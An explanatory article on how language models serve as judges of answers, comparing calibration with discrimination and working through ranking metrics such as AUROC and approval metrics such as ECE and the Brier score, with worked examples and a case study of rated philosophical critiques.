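# Calibration versus capability in how language models judge and critique answers

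## What does it mean for a language model to judge an answer well?

People increasingly use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to check answers as well as write them. Usually the model receives a question and an answer and returns a score, such as 7 out of 10. It may instead pick the better of two answers, accept or reject a single answer, or write a *critique*, a written account of what is wrong with an answer or argument. A model that does any of this is a *judge*. If it judges its own answer, the judgement is a *self-evaluation*.

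Judging whether an answer has flaws is a different task from describing them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to summarise some aspect of a text, to say whether a summary had flaws, and to write a critique of it. In one of their examples, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game (the king is Steve from Minecraft). A model could correctly answer "yes" when asked whether this summary has flaws without being able to write that critique.

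Language model judges differ a good deal in how often they are right. The difference might come from the underlying model's capability or from how well its scores match the truth, and these two problems need different remedies.

### Where judges work

The most visible use of model judges is grading benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models. Long free-form answers cannot be marked with a simple answer key. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, instead uses a model judge to check each planning brief against a list of items. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, regraded all 1,050 briefs and agreed with the original judge on 84.0% of 131,985 item verdicts. Despite their disagreements, the two judges' average scores put sixteen models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical order). Human reviewers also disagree with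 each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of criteria, and a single model judgement agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9%, though that comparison rests on only 28 responses.

Judges also supply rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that gets higher rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains the judge first, because mid-sized models often struggle with complicated grading instructions. Several frontier models grade each response against a rubric (a list of criteria), and the judge learns to reproduce the median of their marks. The alternative is a reward model, which learns to output a single number from examples of preferred answers. *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that a reward model usually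 gives no written explanation and that its criteria are fixed by its training data.

A developer may also generate several attempts at one question and keep the one the judge scores highest, which is called best-of-N. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) prompts the judge for a whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. Only the order of the attempts matters in best-of-N, so a judge that scores every attempt twenty points too low still picks the same one.

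Deciding when to ask a person is more demanding. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-labelled examples to set a confidence threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among the judge's verdicts below a limit the user picks. An unsure judge first searches the web. If it remains unsure, it gives no verdict and flags the case for human review. Whether the judge gives a verdict therefore depends on the level of its score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) also classes reward modelling, rubric-based grading and feedback to students as uses that need calibrated absolute judgements.

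### Calibration, discrimination and severity

*Calibration* is how closely a judge's scores match the share of answers that are correct. If a judge is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are correct. *Discrimination* is how well a judge's scores separate good answers from bad ones, regardless of how high or low the scores are overall. Psychologists who study how people rate their own answers call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity".

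In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) uses two imaginary models to show how far calibration can diverge from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Model A reports 90% confidence in every answer and gets 90% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but because every answer gets the same score, the scores can't show which answers to trust. Model B reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and gets 80% right. It is less well calibrated, since its average confidence is 88%, eight points above its accuracy, and none of the answers it scores at 60% is correct. But its scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so a user who accepts the answers scored at 95% and rejects those scored at 60% will make no mistakes.

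The two faults also differ in how easily a developer can fix them. A simple rule could turn Model B's 95s into 100s and its 60s into zeros, but no rule can help Model A, because its scores are all the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes more generally that developers can often repair calibration after training, while better discrimination typically requires changes to the model or its training.

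In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger system. One version of a small model chose to solve 82.4% of a set of maths problems, close to the 81.8% it could actually solve. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, slightly worse than if it had attempted every problem.

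Judges can also be consistently harsh or lenient, a tendency known in educational measurement as *severity*. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured it by having twelve models mark 977 Portuguese-language essays on the 0–1000 scale of ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam. The judges' average marks spanned 219 points, from 189 below the human marks to 30 above. Every judge's correlation with the human marks fell between .47 and .56, but correlation ignores a constant offset and so does not measure severity.

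Severity is a calibration fault. In its simplest form, it can be corrected by adding a constant to every score, but real judges are not uniformly severe. Sunkavalli found that on two of four sets of English essays, every judge marked strong essays down more than weak ones, while on another set the pattern tended to reverse. *MeditronFO* (2026) similarly reports uneven differences when Gemma-4-31B replaced GPT-4.1, the original grader for the medical benchmark HealthBench. The same model scored 6.4 points lower on one part of the benchmark but higher on the full set and on the hard subset, so no single constant could reconcile the two graders.

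All these properties assume a standard of what is correct, and that standard can be less reliable than it looks. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with the ratings of three experts and, separately, of five crowdworkers. Averaged over four aspects of quality, the judge's scores correlated at 0.550 with the experts' ratings and 0.039 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the other crowdworkers, so they were not rating at random, but they seem to have been rating something other than what the experts rated.

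Trivia questions have answer keys, but the marking can still go wrong. Cacioli first reported that, among four models, the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was. But the automatic marker turned out to have marked 53% of one model's correct answers as wrong, mostly because the model gave them in longer sentences. With the labels corrected, the inverse relation weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

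### Getting a score out of a model

There are four common ways to obtain a score.

- **The probability of "true".** The user shows the model a question and an answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and divides the probability the model gives to "True" as its next word by the total for "True" and "False". The usual name for this is P(True).
- **A stated number.** The model simply writes its confidence; the prompt in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) asks for a probability between 0 and 1 and nothing else.
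- **Agreement among samples.** The user puts the same question to the model several times and takes the share of matching answers as the score.
- **The average over digits.** The judge rates an answer on a scale such as 1 to 9, and the user weights each digit by the probability the model gives it.

The choice between a judge's most likely score and its average score can change the verdict. Suppose a judge gives 60% to the digit 7 and 40% to 8 for one answer, and 60% to 7 and 40% to 6 for another. Taking the most likely digit produces a tie at 7, while the averages are 7.4 and 6.6. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two methods over several models and tasks in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, and the average picked the preferred answer more often in 92 of 120 cases.

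Evidence on the other methods is mixed. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, review research in which scores read from the model's probabilities tend to separate correct answers from wrong ones better than stated numbers do. But Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two model families on 100 trivia questions and found that stated numbers did very well. A randomly chosen correct answer received a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time, compared with 77% to 79% for agreement among samples. The models made only nine and eight errors, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Agreement did worse because a model that has learned something false will repeat it. In six of the seventeen errors, every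 extra sample backed the wrong answer.

Meyer and colleagues also asked about the same fixed answers again in equivalent words. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, enough to flip between 4% and 9% of decisions at a threshold of 0.8. A model's confidence can also depend on who appears to have written the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this by placing the same multiple-choice answer in either the model's own turn or the user's, then asking the model how confident it is that the answer is correct. It finds that models are overconfident in answers presented as their own. Self-evaluation therefore needs separate testing, even when the question and answer are identical.

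### Three meanings of capability

*Capability* is what a model can do, and claims that "better models make better judges" may refer to any of three measurements.

One is size, counted in parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) or in the computing power spent on training. Size is convenient within a single family of models but unreliable elsewhere. Narayanan's judges all came from one family, Qwen2.5, and their correlation with experts rose from 0.133 at half a billion parameters to 0.550 at 32 billion. Even so, the model with 3 billion did worse than the one with 1.5 billion. In *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small judges, top models judged maths answers with 92–97% accuracy but answers to HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with only 76–80%. *SLMJury* attributes most of the spread between judges to this gap between subjects, not to parameter count.

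Capability can also mean accuracy at solving the problems whose answers the model judges. This is probably the most relevant sense, since a model that can work out the answer has something to compare with. But when models judge their own answers, this accuracy also affects how well calibrated they appear. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem. Suppose two models both report complete certainty in every answer, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points for the first and 40 for the second, although both express confidence the same way. The paper's remedy includes having both models judge the same pool of answers.

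Finally, a model's score on general benchmarks is related to how well it judges, but not closely enough to choose a judge by. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), which tests judges of whether responses are safe, broad knowledge scores correlated with judging performance at 0.62 on one set of prompts and 0.68 on another, with many exceptions.

Studies disagree on whether more capable models judge more strictly. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had twelve models mark one another, and the higher-ranked models tended to give lower marks (a correlation of −0.685). *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that strictness did not follow capability, and that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest on another.

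### Two simple answers

One simple view is that more capable models are more reliable judges because they detect more errors. If a model cannot follow a proof, no adjustment to its scores will reveal the faulty step. The rise in expert agreement across Narayanan's models fits this view, as does Steyvers and Peters's observation that larger models tend to have both better calibration and better discrimination.

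The other simple answer is that a model may have the knowledge it needs but report it badly. Saunders and colleagues checked whether models' written critiques catch up with their yes-or-no verdicts as the models grow. They found no clear trend, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques.

The results of Wang and colleagues illustrate that both answers can be true of the same judges. Their small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, picked the preferred answer 69.6% of the time when it reasoned in writing and the researchers took its most likely digit. With no further training, the same model reached 79.3% when it skipped the written reasoning and the researchers took the average over digits. The much stronger GPT-4o went from 85.1% to 88.0% under the same change, so better reading of the scores narrowed the gap between the models from about 15 points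 to about 9.

Which judge looks better depends partly on the metric. Among Sunkavalli's twelve essay judges, Anthropic's premium model Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation with the human marks, .56, against .50 for Amazon's cheap Nova 2 Lite. But Nova 2 Lite had the smaller typical error (root mean square), at 165 points against 216. Most of that difference comes from severity, as Opus 4.6 marked 147 points below the human level on average and Nova 2 Lite only 23. Correcting for each judge's average offset would reduce the errors to roughly 158 for Opus 4.6 and 163 for Nova 2 Lite, a difference too small to mean much.

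## How do ranking metrics and approval metrics differ?

Suppose two judges score the same ten answers, six of which are correct. Judge A gives every correct answer 0.95 and every wrong one 0.85. Judge B gives all ten answers 0.6. (Cacioli's two imaginary models have the opposite labels; here, A is the judge that tells right answers from wrong ones.) A ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but its scores for the wrong ones are far too high. B's scores don't distinguish between the answers at all, but B is perfectly calibrated because 0.6 is the share of answers that are correct.

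Which judge looks better depends on the kind of metric. A *ranking metric* uses only the order in which a judge places answers. An *approval metric* uses the judge's verdicts or scores themselves. "Approval metric" is not a standard term, and the metrics it covers do not always give consistent results.

In the formulas, $s_i$ is the score a judge gives to answer $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and $n$ is the number of answers.

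### Metrics that use only the order

The simplest ranking metric is pairwise accuracy. Take every pair in which one answer is better than the other, and let $C$ be the number of pairs the judge puts in the right order, $D$ the number it puts in the wrong order, and $T$ the number it ties. Then

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{C + T/2}{C + D + T}$$

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses the error-rate form of this measure to test how well models rate critiques of arguments on topics such as ethics and decision theory. Human experts rated the same critiques from 0 to 1. The reported error rate weights each mistake by the gap between the expert's two ratings. If the expert gave 0.45 and 0.43, a model that prefers the lower-rated critique is penalized 0.02, and one that rates them equally is penalized 0.01. This seems sensible, since a gap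 of 0.02 may well be noise.

AUROC does the same count over all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0} \sum_{i \text{ correct}} \; \sum_{j \text{ wrong}} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

$n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers, and $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The ten answers make 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A orders all 24 correctly, so its AUROC is 1. B ties all 24, and each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5, the same as guessing. A judge that ordered every pair wrongly would get 0.

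Pairwise accuracy and AUROC can differ because researchers usually compute pairwise accuracy within each question and AUROC across all questions. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to the correct answer and 0.7 to the wrong answer on an easy question, and 0.6 and 0.4 on a hard one. The order is right within each question, so pairwise accuracy is 1. But the wrong answer to the easy question scores higher than the correct answer to the hard one, so only three of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are in order, and AUROC is 0.75. Pairwise accuracy is useful for choosing among several attempts at one problem, and AUROC for deciding which of a thousand answers to check by hand.

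Kendall's tau is most useful when answers have grades and are not simply right or wrong:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D + T}$$

Kendall's tau runs from −1 (every pair reversed) to 1 (every pair in order). Suppose an expert rates four critiques 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the judge swaps the middle two. Five of the six pairs are in order, so pairwise accuracy is 0.83 and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. On the same pairs, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy, minus one, which is why Cooper and colleagues call the two essentially equivalent. Over the 24 pairs of correct and wrong answers, A's tau is 1 and B's is 0. Versions of tau differ in how they treat ties, so published values for judges with many tied scores may not be comparable.

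### Metrics that use the verdicts and scores themselves

If a user accepts every answer that scores at least some threshold $t$, two rates describe the result:

$$\text{true approval rate}(t) = \frac{\text{correct answers with } s_i \ge t}{\text{all correct answers}}$$

$$\text{false approval rate}(t) = \frac{\text{wrong answers with } s_i \ge t}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

Most papers call these the true and false positive rates, as *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (2026) does. At a threshold of 0.5, Judge A approves all ten answers, including the four wrong ones, so both rates are 100%. At 0.9, A still approves all six correct answers but rejects all four wrong ones. No threshold does this for Judge B, because B approves every answer at thresholds up to 0.6 and none at higher ones.

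These rates give a second way to compute AUROC. It is the area under the curve that plots the true approval rate against the false approval rate as the threshold moves from high to low. A's curve passes through the ideal corner, where the true rate is 100% and the false rate is 0. B's curve has only two points, one for rejecting everything and one for accepting everything, and half the square lies under the straight line between them. So a perfect AUROC means that a perfect threshold exists, but a user who picks 0.5 because it seems natural may miss it.

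The remaining approval metrics measure how far the scores are from the truth. Mean absolute error is the average distance:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i |s_i - y_i|$$

A is off by 0.05 on six answers and by 0.85 on four, which averages 0.37. B is off by 0.4 on six and by 0.6 on four, which averages 0.48.

Expected calibration error (ECE) first sorts the answers into bins by score. In each bin it compares the average score with the share of answers that are correct, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

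$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n} \left| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{average score}_b \right|$$

$n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. Researchers choose the number of bins. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses ten of equal width by default, and *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026) uses fifteen. With ten bins, A's two scores fall into different bins, with gaps of 0.05 and 0.85, and its ECE is 0.37. With five bins, both scores fall into the bin from 0.8 to 1, where the average score is 0.91 and the accuracy is 0.6, so A's ECE drops to 0.31 even though the judge hasn't changed. B's ECE is 0 with either number of bins.

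The Brier score is the average squared distance:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2$$

This is (6 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.85²)/10 = 0.2905 for A and (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24 for B.

| Metric | Better | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | higher | 1 | 0.5 |
| Kendall's tau (correct–wrong pairs) | higher | 1 | 0 |
| False approval rate at 0.5 | lower | 100% | 100% |
| Mean absolute error | lower | 0.37 | 0.48 |
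| ECE (ten bins) | lower | 0.37 | 0 |
| Brier score | lower | 0.2905 | 0.24 |

ECE and the Brier score give a better score to the judge that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, while mean absolute error and the ranking metrics give a better score to the other judge. Real judges can also switch order depending on the metric, as Sunkavalli's essay markers did.

### Splitting the Brier score

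The Brier score and its best-known decomposition both come from weather forecasting. The decomposition separates error due to miscalibration from error due to poor discrimination. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) traces it to Murphy in 1973.

First, group the answers by score. Let group $k$ contain $n_k$ answers that all have the score $s_k$, and let $o_k$ be the share of them that are correct. Within a group, the squared errors add up to

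$$\sum_{i \in k} (s_k - y_i)^2 = n_k (s_k - o_k)^2 + n_k\, o_k (1 - o_k)$$

The first term is the gap between the score and the group's actual success rate. The second is the spread of right and wrong answers inside the group, which a single score cannot capture. The cross term is zero because the differences between the outcomes and their average add up to zero.

The spread inside the groups depends on how well the scores sort the answers. Let $\bar{o}$ be the base rate, the share of all answers that are correct. The total spread of outcomes is $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$, and it equals the average spread inside the groups plus the spread between them. Subtracting the spread between groups from the total leaves the spread inside them, so

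$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k (s_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The name "reliability" is confusing because the term measures miscalibration, so a high value is bad. A high resolution is good, and this term is subtracted. Uncertainty depends only on the answers, so it is the same for every judge, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

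Judge A scores every correct answer 0.95 and every incorrect answer 0.85, so its answers form two groups. Its reliability term is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.85² = 0.2905, and its resolution is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Judge B gives every answer the same score, which equals the fraction of answers that are correct, so both terms are zero.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
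|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.2905 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.2905 |
| Judge B | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

A's resolution cancels the uncertainty completely, so its whole Brier score is miscalibration. Changing its 0.95s to 1 and its 0.85s to 0 would bring the Brier score down to zero. B has no miscalibration, so no rule that adjusts its scores can bring its Brier score below 0.24, and moving them away from 0.6 makes it worse. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) suggests that a useful forecast should have a Brier score below the uncertainty term, which is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate. A fails this test, and B only equals the benchmark. The result is fair to A if a user takes its scores at face value, but it doesn't show how well A could do if its scores were rescaled.

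*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) showed that the split exists for strictly proper scoring rules in general, not just squared error. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating its honest probability.

Resolution is easy to misread because it doesn't depend on whether the higher scores go to true or false answers. Prati and Johari (2026) point out in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that a forecaster who gives 0 to everything true and 1 to everything false has the highest possible resolution. The same forecaster's AUROC would be 0.

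The split is also misleading when every score is different. Suppose B's scores were 0.601, 0.602 and so on up to 0.610, in no particular order. Each answer would then form its own group, with a success rate of either 0 or 1. Resolution would jump from 0 to 0.24, as if B separated the answers perfectly, and the reliability term would rise by about the same amount, offsetting the change. To avoid this, researchers put nearby scores into bins, as for ECE, or fit a curve that maps scores to success rates and is not allowed to fall as the score rises. Prati and Johari show that the split is also exact for binned scores, but it then describes a simplified judge that gives every answer its bin's average score.

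### What happens when the scores are rescaled

A rule for changing scores is strictly increasing if the higher of any two scores stays higher. Squaring scores between 0 and 1 is one example. Another is temperature scaling, a common recalibration method that uses one fixed setting to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme.

No such rule can change AUROC. If one answer scores above another before the change, it still does afterwards, and tied answers stay tied, so every pair contributes the same amount to the sum. Pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau stay the same for the same reason.

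The Brier score can change even when the ranking of answers does not. Squaring A's scores turns 0.95 into 0.9025 and 0.85 into 0.7225. A's AUROC is still 1, but its Brier score falls from 0.2905 to about 0.2145. A now has a better Brier score than B, at 0.24, although squaring adds no information about any answer.

Squaring can also worsen the Brier score. In Prati and Johari's worked example of twelve scores, squaring raises it from 0.271 to 0.351 and leaves every ranking measure unchanged. They also give a second set of scores with the same Brier score as the original but an average AUROC of 0.44 instead of 0.72, so neither metric can substitute for the other.

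The rule has to be strictly increasing. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) notes that a rule that merges different scores can change AUROC by creating ties. For example, rounding A's scores to the nearest whole number turns them all into 1 and lowers A's AUROC to 0.5.

Language models often round this way without being asked. Amin and colleagues had four judges state the probability that each of 517 programs would pass a programming contest's tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro used only ten distinct values under the main set-up and gave exactly 1.00 to 181 programs. Neither a threshold nor a later adjustment of the scores can separate those 181.

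Ranking metrics such as AUROC ignore the scale of the scores, which can be a strength or a weakness depending on what the scores are for. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values. A scale-dependent metric would penalise both signals for properties the study was not examining. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) argues that AUROC is inadequate for autonomous systems, which need their reported confidence to match the true probability of being correct.

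The choice of metric also follows academic habit. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that work on calibration commonly reports the Brier score, while work on "uncertainty quantification" commonly reports AUROC. Results from the two literatures can therefore be hard to compare, even when they concern the same models.

### Why squared error rewards timid scores

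Imagine a judge that is right about 80% of answers and has no idea which 80%. It could report its verdicts boldly, with 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong". Its squared error is then 0 on four answers out of five and 1 on the fifth, for a Brier score of 0.20. If it reports 0.83 and 0.17 instead, its Brier score is

$$0.8 \times 0.17^2 + 0.2 \times 0.83^2 \approx 0.161$$

In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the less confident version accepts and rejects the same answers at a threshold of 0.5, but its Brier score is about a fifth lower. They see this as a problem for comparing judges.

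The reason is that squaring makes large errors disproportionately expensive. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the judge scores it $q$, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The judge can't change $p(1-p)$, so it can only lower the total by shrinking $(q-p)^2$, which is zero when $q$ equals $p$. With $p$ at 0.8, the lowest possible total is 0.16, and a $q$ of 0.83 gives 0.1609.

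Squared error therefore rewards a judge for being honest about its own error rate, but caution beyond that point makes its score worse. A judge that moved all the way to 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, no better than the bold one. People who will read the scores as probabilities should want this honesty. But a weak judge gains the most by moving towards the middle, so a test that uses squared error may reward modesty when the tester wanted to measure insight. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few frontier models had a lower squared error on their critiques than a constant guess of the average rating, a little over 0.3.

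Mean absolute error has the opposite bias. The bold judge's mean absolute error is 0.20 and the timid judge's is 0.8 × 0.17 + 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.302. The expected absolute error is $p + (1-2p)q$, which falls as $q$ rises whenever $p$ is above one half, so the best score for any answer more likely right than wrong is 1. Prati and Johari note that mean absolute error is therefore not a proper scoring rule. A judge that gave all ten answers a score of 1 would have a mean absolute error of 0.40, lower than B's 0.48, although it is no better than B at telling right answers from wrong ones and is much worse calibrated.

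Absolute error makes more sense when the standard is a grade, because no probability is involved. If an expert rates a critique 0.35 and a judge rates it 0.5, the judge is off by 0.15.

### What each kind of metric leaves out

Ranking metrics do not measure whether even the best answer is good enough. If a model makes five attempts at a hard problem and all five are wrong, the one the judge ranks highest is wrong too. AUROC cannot count this as a failure, because it compares correct answers with wrong ones and here there are no correct answers. Judge A would give all five attempts 0.85, so a user with a threshold of 0.5 would get no warning. Cooper and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a researcher who wants to find out whether a model can write a very strong critique needs a judge whose 0.9 means roughly what an expert's 0.9 means.

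Comparing critiques only within a question also leaves out some data. Of the 442 argument texts in Cooper and colleagues' dataset with at least one rated critique, 163 have only one. The ranking metric excludes these texts because they have no second critique to compare.

The main weakness of approval metrics is that they mix a judge's skill with its guess about the base rate, which is the score it would give an answer before reading it. Judges that give every answer the same score are all equally useless at telling answers apart, but their Brier scores can differ. On the ten answers, a constant score of 0.6 has a Brier score of 0.24, while 0.3 and 0.9 both have 0.33. The first judge does better only because its score happens to match the share of correct answers.

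A different split of the Brier score shows how much of a judge's error comes from this. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) divides the score into three parts: the squared gap between the average score and the base rate, a penalty for scores that vary too much or too little, and a penalty for imperfect correlation with the outcomes. A's average score is 0.91 and the base rate is 0.6, so the first part is 0.31², or about 0.096. The second part is about 0.194, because A's scores differ by only 0.1 when the outcomes differ by 1. The third part adds nothing, because the correlation is perfect. Subtracting 0.31 from all of A's scores would remove the first part and lower its Brier score to about 0.194, which is better than B's.

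Approval rates have a related problem, since a judge can lower its false approval rate by approving less. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for models that may decline to answer. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%, but the second might do as well as the first if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. Even withholding answers at random reduces the number of wrong ones. Similarly, if a judge rejected a random half of all answers and judged the rest as before, its false approval rate would halve. Only the matching fall in its true approval rate would reveal this, so the two rates are of little use separately.

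Easy cases can also dominate averages over absolute errors, another concern that Cooper and colleagues raise. Suppose an expert rates nineteen critiques 0 and one critique 1. A judge that gives the good critique 1 and the bad ones 0.1 has a mean absolute error of 0.095. A judge that gives all twenty 0 misses the only good critique but has a lower error of 0.05.

Finally, the base rate can determine which judge has the better Brier score, even if both judges keep scoring the same way. Prati and Johari write the Brier score as an average of the squared error on correct answers and the squared error on wrong ones, weighted by the base rate. These errors are 0.0025 and 0.7225 for A, and 0.16 and 0.36 for B. If nine in ten answers were correct instead of six, A's Brier score would fall to 0.0745 and B's only to 0.18. The two scores are equal at a base rate of about 70%, and above that A's is better.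 A's AUROC would stay at 1 and B's at 0.5 whatever the base rate.

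## Do the two kinds of metric pick the same best judge?

In their dataset of critiques, Cooper and colleagues scored many models with both kinds of metric. The results matched closely on which models were best and much less on the rest.

### Two losses for the same ratings

Cooper and colleagues study what they call conceptual questions, which have no known answer and no agreed method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by weighing arguments. An example is whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory. Cooper and colleagues assume that people who disagree about the conclusion can still agree on whether a particular objection is any good.

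The dataset has 442 position texts, mostly from books, magazines, blogs and forums, and 951 critiques of them. Models wrote 478 of the critiques. The authors chose some of these because their best judges disagreed about them.

Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. *Centrality* is how important the attacked point is to the position, and *strength* is how well the attack succeeds. The other five are correctness, clarity, "dead weight" (how much of the text is irrelevant), "single issue" (how far the critique keeps to one point) and an overall rating. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and her ratings are the standard for ranking the models.

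One of the positions is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what somebody believes. Cooper gave the critique an overall rating of 0, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Cooper gave a 1 to another critique, in which the hidden "ought" is said to be in the second premise.

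The first metric is the *weighted pairwise ranking error*. It uses only the overall ratings and only compares critiques of the same position. The penalty for a pair in the wrong order is the gap between the expert's two ratings, and the penalty for a tie is half that gap. The metric averages these penalties over the pairs within each position, and then over positions.

The second metric, the *custom weighted loss*, compares the ratings themselves. Writing $\Delta$ for the absolute difference between the expert's rating and the model's, it is

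$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{centrality} \times \text{strength}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}$$

The loss uses centrality and strength only as a product because raters often can't tell a strong attack on a minor point from a weak attack on a major one. If the expert rates clarity below 0.5, the loss is $0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}}$, because an expert who can't understand a critique can't reliably rate its strength.

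On the bad critique about Aunt Dahlia, Opus 4 differed from Cooper on strength (0.9 against 0), correctness (1 against 0) and the overall rating (0.9 against 0). Its custom loss is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73, where 1 is the worst possible. But if Opus 4 gave the good critique 0.95, its ranking loss on the pair would be zero.

### Agreement at the top, disagreement below

GPT-5 had the lowest loss on both metrics. The same ten models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, take the first ten places in both tables, in slightly different orders. The rank correlation between the two tables is about 0.85 across the 28 models that appear in both, but only about 0.45 across the 18 models outside the top ten.

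| Model | Ranking loss | Custom loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 0.312 |
| Random scores | 0.173 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.174 | 0.358 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash came 12th of 42 models by ranking loss but 24th of 29 by custom loss. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ordered critiques no better than chance, yet its custom loss was 0.017 lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, a gap small enough to be luck. GPT-5 nano is a more convincing case. It also ordered critiques worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its custom loss was 0.063 lower.

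The two losses differ in more than whether they measure calibration or discrimination, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's results don't necessarily mean that it discriminates well but is badly calibrated. Half of the custom loss comes from ratings other than the overall one. The custom loss also covers 933 critiques, including those that are the only critique of their position, whereas the ranking loss covers 856 pairs from 255 positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash might be too generous, bad at rating correctness, or bad at telling a strong critique of one position from a weak critique of another. Any of these would raise its custom loss without affecting its ranking loss.

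Squared error would change the results again, since only a few frontier models beat a constant guess of the average rating by that measure. The constant guess scores every pair as a tie, so its ranking loss equals that of random scores, and 40 of the 42 models had a lower one.

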